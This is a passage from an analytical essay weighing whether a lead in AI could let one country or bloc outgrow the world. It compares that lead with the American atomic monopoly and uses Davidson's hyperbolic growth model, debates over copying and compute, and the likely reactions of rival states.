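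The atomic monopoly also differed in kind from an AI lead. The Soviet Union had no bomb at all until August 1949, whereas a Chinese company seven months behind has models roughly as good as the leader's were seven months ago. The lead is worth little for any military or commercial use for which those older models were already good enough. The leader has a monopoly only on uses that have become possible since then, and each monopoly is probably brief.

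### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

Davidson's essay for Forethought considers how a temporary AI lead might become overwhelming without a war. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), together with robots that can do physical work, could make bigger economies grow faster. An economy could use its output to make more AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output.

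The model uses a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Turning the equation upside down makes it easier to use:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

The reciprocal of every country's output therefore falls by the same amount over a given period. Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, and they do not trade. When the leader has grown tenfold to 600, the reciprocal of its output has fallen from 1/60 to 1/600, or by 0.015. The reciprocal for the rest of the world has also fallen by 0.015, from 0.025 to 0.010, so its output is 100. The leader's share of world output has risen from 60% to about 86%.

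The formula gives infinite output once kt reaches 1/60, which obviously can't happen. But that date is a convenient way to measure how quickly the gap opens:

| Time elapsed before the formula breaks down | Leader | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 75% | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The rest of the world gets richer throughout and ends with almost three times its original output. Most of the divergence happens late. Halfway through, the leader's share has risen by only seven percentage points.

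If no countries traded, the largest would outgrow each of the others even if it began with much less than half of world output. But countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If a country with 25 per cent of world output cut itself off while the rest traded freely, it would be competing with a bloc three times its size, and the bloc would outgrow it. A country or bloc can be sure of outgrowing everyone else only if it begins with more than half of world output.

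### Did the America of 1945 have enough?

The United States produced less than half of the world's output in 1945 on every defensible estimate. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which hyperbolic growth began that year, with the United States on one side and the rest of the world trading as a bloc on the other.

| Estimate of American output | Starting share | More than half? | American share once the rest had grown tenfold |
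|---|---|---|---|
| PPP, low | 30% | No | 7% |
| PPP, high | 35% | No | 9% |
| Market exchange rates, low | 40% | No | 14% |
| Market exchange rates, high | 47% | No | 31% |

A few percentage points make a great difference near the threshold. If the United States had produced half of the world's output, as is popularly claimed, it would have been exactly at the threshold, and neither it nor the rest of the world would have pulled ahead. The choice of exchange rate for measuring output would matter far more in this kind of world than it did in the real one.

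It is hard to say which measure best suits Davidson's model. The output that matters is whatever can produce more AI, robots and factories. PPP captures more of what a country can build from its own resources, but it also includes haircuts and restaurant meals, which don't speed up growth. On manufacturing alone, the United States was much closer to the threshold, with a share of 49 per cent in 1947 and perhaps more than half in 1945.

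A bloc could have met the threshold more easily. In 1950, on Maddison's figures, the United States and Western Europe together produced about 53 per cent of world output at PPP. Today, according to Forethought, the United States has about 25 per cent of world output (at market exchange rates), and with its allies it has more than half. The US share at PPP is lower still, so the United States alone is now further from the threshold than it was in 1945.

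Davidson's route to 70 per cent relies on a precedent from the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. Eight times America's 25 per cent share would exceed 100 per cent, so the eightfold rise presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output. A single precedent is a weak basis for a forecast. Britain's rise also took generations, and other countries copied its machines.

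### Trade, foreign inputs and copying

A leader with more than half of world output might still need the rest of the world. No country makes advanced chips by itself, and the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

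This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of equal losses. If a break cut the leader's output to a third but the rest of the world's only to a half, a 60 to 40 split would become 20 to 20, and the leader would have lost its advantage. Whether that happened would depend on details such as how long it took to replace a Dutch chip-making machine, which can't be inferred from a share of GDP.

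Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy a product, take it apart and learn from it. This is partly why Japan and later China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time. According to Davidson, that graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

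To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling profitable products abroad. Davidson also expects much of the new manufacturing to be in other countries, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American AI might direct German workers to build better robots in a German factory, but the robots would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. The most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to keep AGI from authoritarian countries.

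Members of such a bloc would have another reason to hesitate: if 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast of very rapid AI progress, thinks copying would matter much less during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If research runs at a hundred times its normal pace and a rival needs a year to copy a product, the leader will have made a century's worth of progress in that year. Spying would also become harder, since few people would know the secrets once AI systems did the research.

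On these assumptions, a six-month lead is equivalent to 50 years of ordinary progress. Four years of ordinary progress, about the length of the American atomic monopoly, would take about 15 days. Kokotajlo thinks even a fairly small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. He and Kokotajlo were partly picturing different situations. German engineers can copy quickly if Germany can buy AI nearly as good as the leader's, but Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if the leader keeps its best systems to itself and Germany has to rely on people or much weaker AI. Davidson accepted that catching up could then be too slow, at least until software progress levelled off. After that, followers might still have years to recover if factories and robots took a long time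 to build. Kokotajlo expects software and industrial growth to overlap, which would leave followers less time.

A short lead also gives suppliers a good alternative to dealing with the leader. Davidson pointed out that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and deal with its rival six months later. Kokotajlo replied that the leader might bribe, hack or buy its way around such a supplier. Even so, a supplier can more easily wait six months than four years.

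### How long could an AI lead last?

Some evidence suggests that AI has started to speed up AI research, though nothing close to a hundredfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check the result.

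In response, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but has changed position less on an intelligence explosion, still considering it far from inevitable. Twice the speed without a serious shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views, but experiments also need chips, and a shortage could still slow progress later.

If only the leader's research sped up, its lead would grow by more than the usual measure shows. Suppose the leader doubles its speed while a follower four months behind keeps to the old pace. A year later, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the follower has made one. The follower has just reached a level the leader passed eight months earlier, so the measured lag is eight months. But the follower needs another 16 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. In practice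 the follower would probably speed up too, since it also has AI, so these figures are closer to an upper limit.

The compute lead could produce a similar effect. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. This speedup is roughly the square root of the compute advantage, because each additional researcher or experiment adds less than the one before. If the same rule applied, a ninefold compute advantage would make research three times as fast.

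Compute can also be used to run AI. In Parrack's example, China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half of its compute into research and an American company matches that amount, China has 0.5 units left and the United States has 8.5, so the United States can run 17 times as much AI for everything else. This advantage resembles the American margins in factories and gold more closely than the lead in models does, because a rival can't quickly reproduce such a large stock of compute.

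A trained AI model is much easier to steal than the atomic bomb was. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or the methods behind them. Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union about two years in the 1940s, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it.

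Wang, who puts the current American lead in models at six to nine months, has become more pessimistic about China over the past year. Wang used to think that China's electricity supply, engineers and manufacturing would let it win in the longer run if it could get enough chips, but the compute gap is now widening. Freedom Frequency puts the American lead in chips at a decade, which, if correct, would be more than twice as long as the atomic monopoly. But the Chinese government is spending heavily to build its chip industry, and similar forecasts went badly wrong in the 1940s.

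Davidson's calculation for a single company gives some idea of how long a lead would have to last to be economically decisive. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A company that began with $1 trillion of it would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in nine months, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, expecting capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, but later found faster growth more plausible.

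If its capital doubled every year, the company would need more than eight and a half years, or twice the length of the atomic monopoly, even if nobody else's capital grew. To get there within a lead as long as the monopoly, it would have to double its capital about every six months. A country would need less time because it starts with far more capital. But a lead of three to nine months would not be enough by itself unless factories could multiply at speeds no economy has approached.

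### Would rivals wait?

Forethought's essay deliberately leaves out military intervention. This is a large omission, because a rival that expects to become irrelevant has a strong reason to act before that happens. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. China could react well before then, since leaders act on what they expect.

The same problem arises with resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson argues that a country far ahead could make a temporary lead permanent by taking most of the solar system's energy and materials, of which the Earth has a tiny fraction. Without those resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. But other countries might foresee such a move and refuse to let one country take more than its share.

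Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, at a time when the United States had almost no bombs left. He did not attack the United States, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, though some Americans favoured doing so. On that precedent, a country trailing in AI would be more likely to begin with smuggling, theft and a national programme than with a war. But this is only one case, and Soviet leaders could reasonably hope to have their own bomb in a few years. A government that expected to fall further behind every month might take more risks.

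In Davidson's model, a rival can close the gap most easily at the beginning. At a 60 to 40 split, it needs to take ten points of the leader's share to remove the advantage, whether by adding allies, copying technology or keeping the leader out of its markets. When the split reaches 75 to 25, three-quarters of the time has passed and the rival needs to take 25 points.
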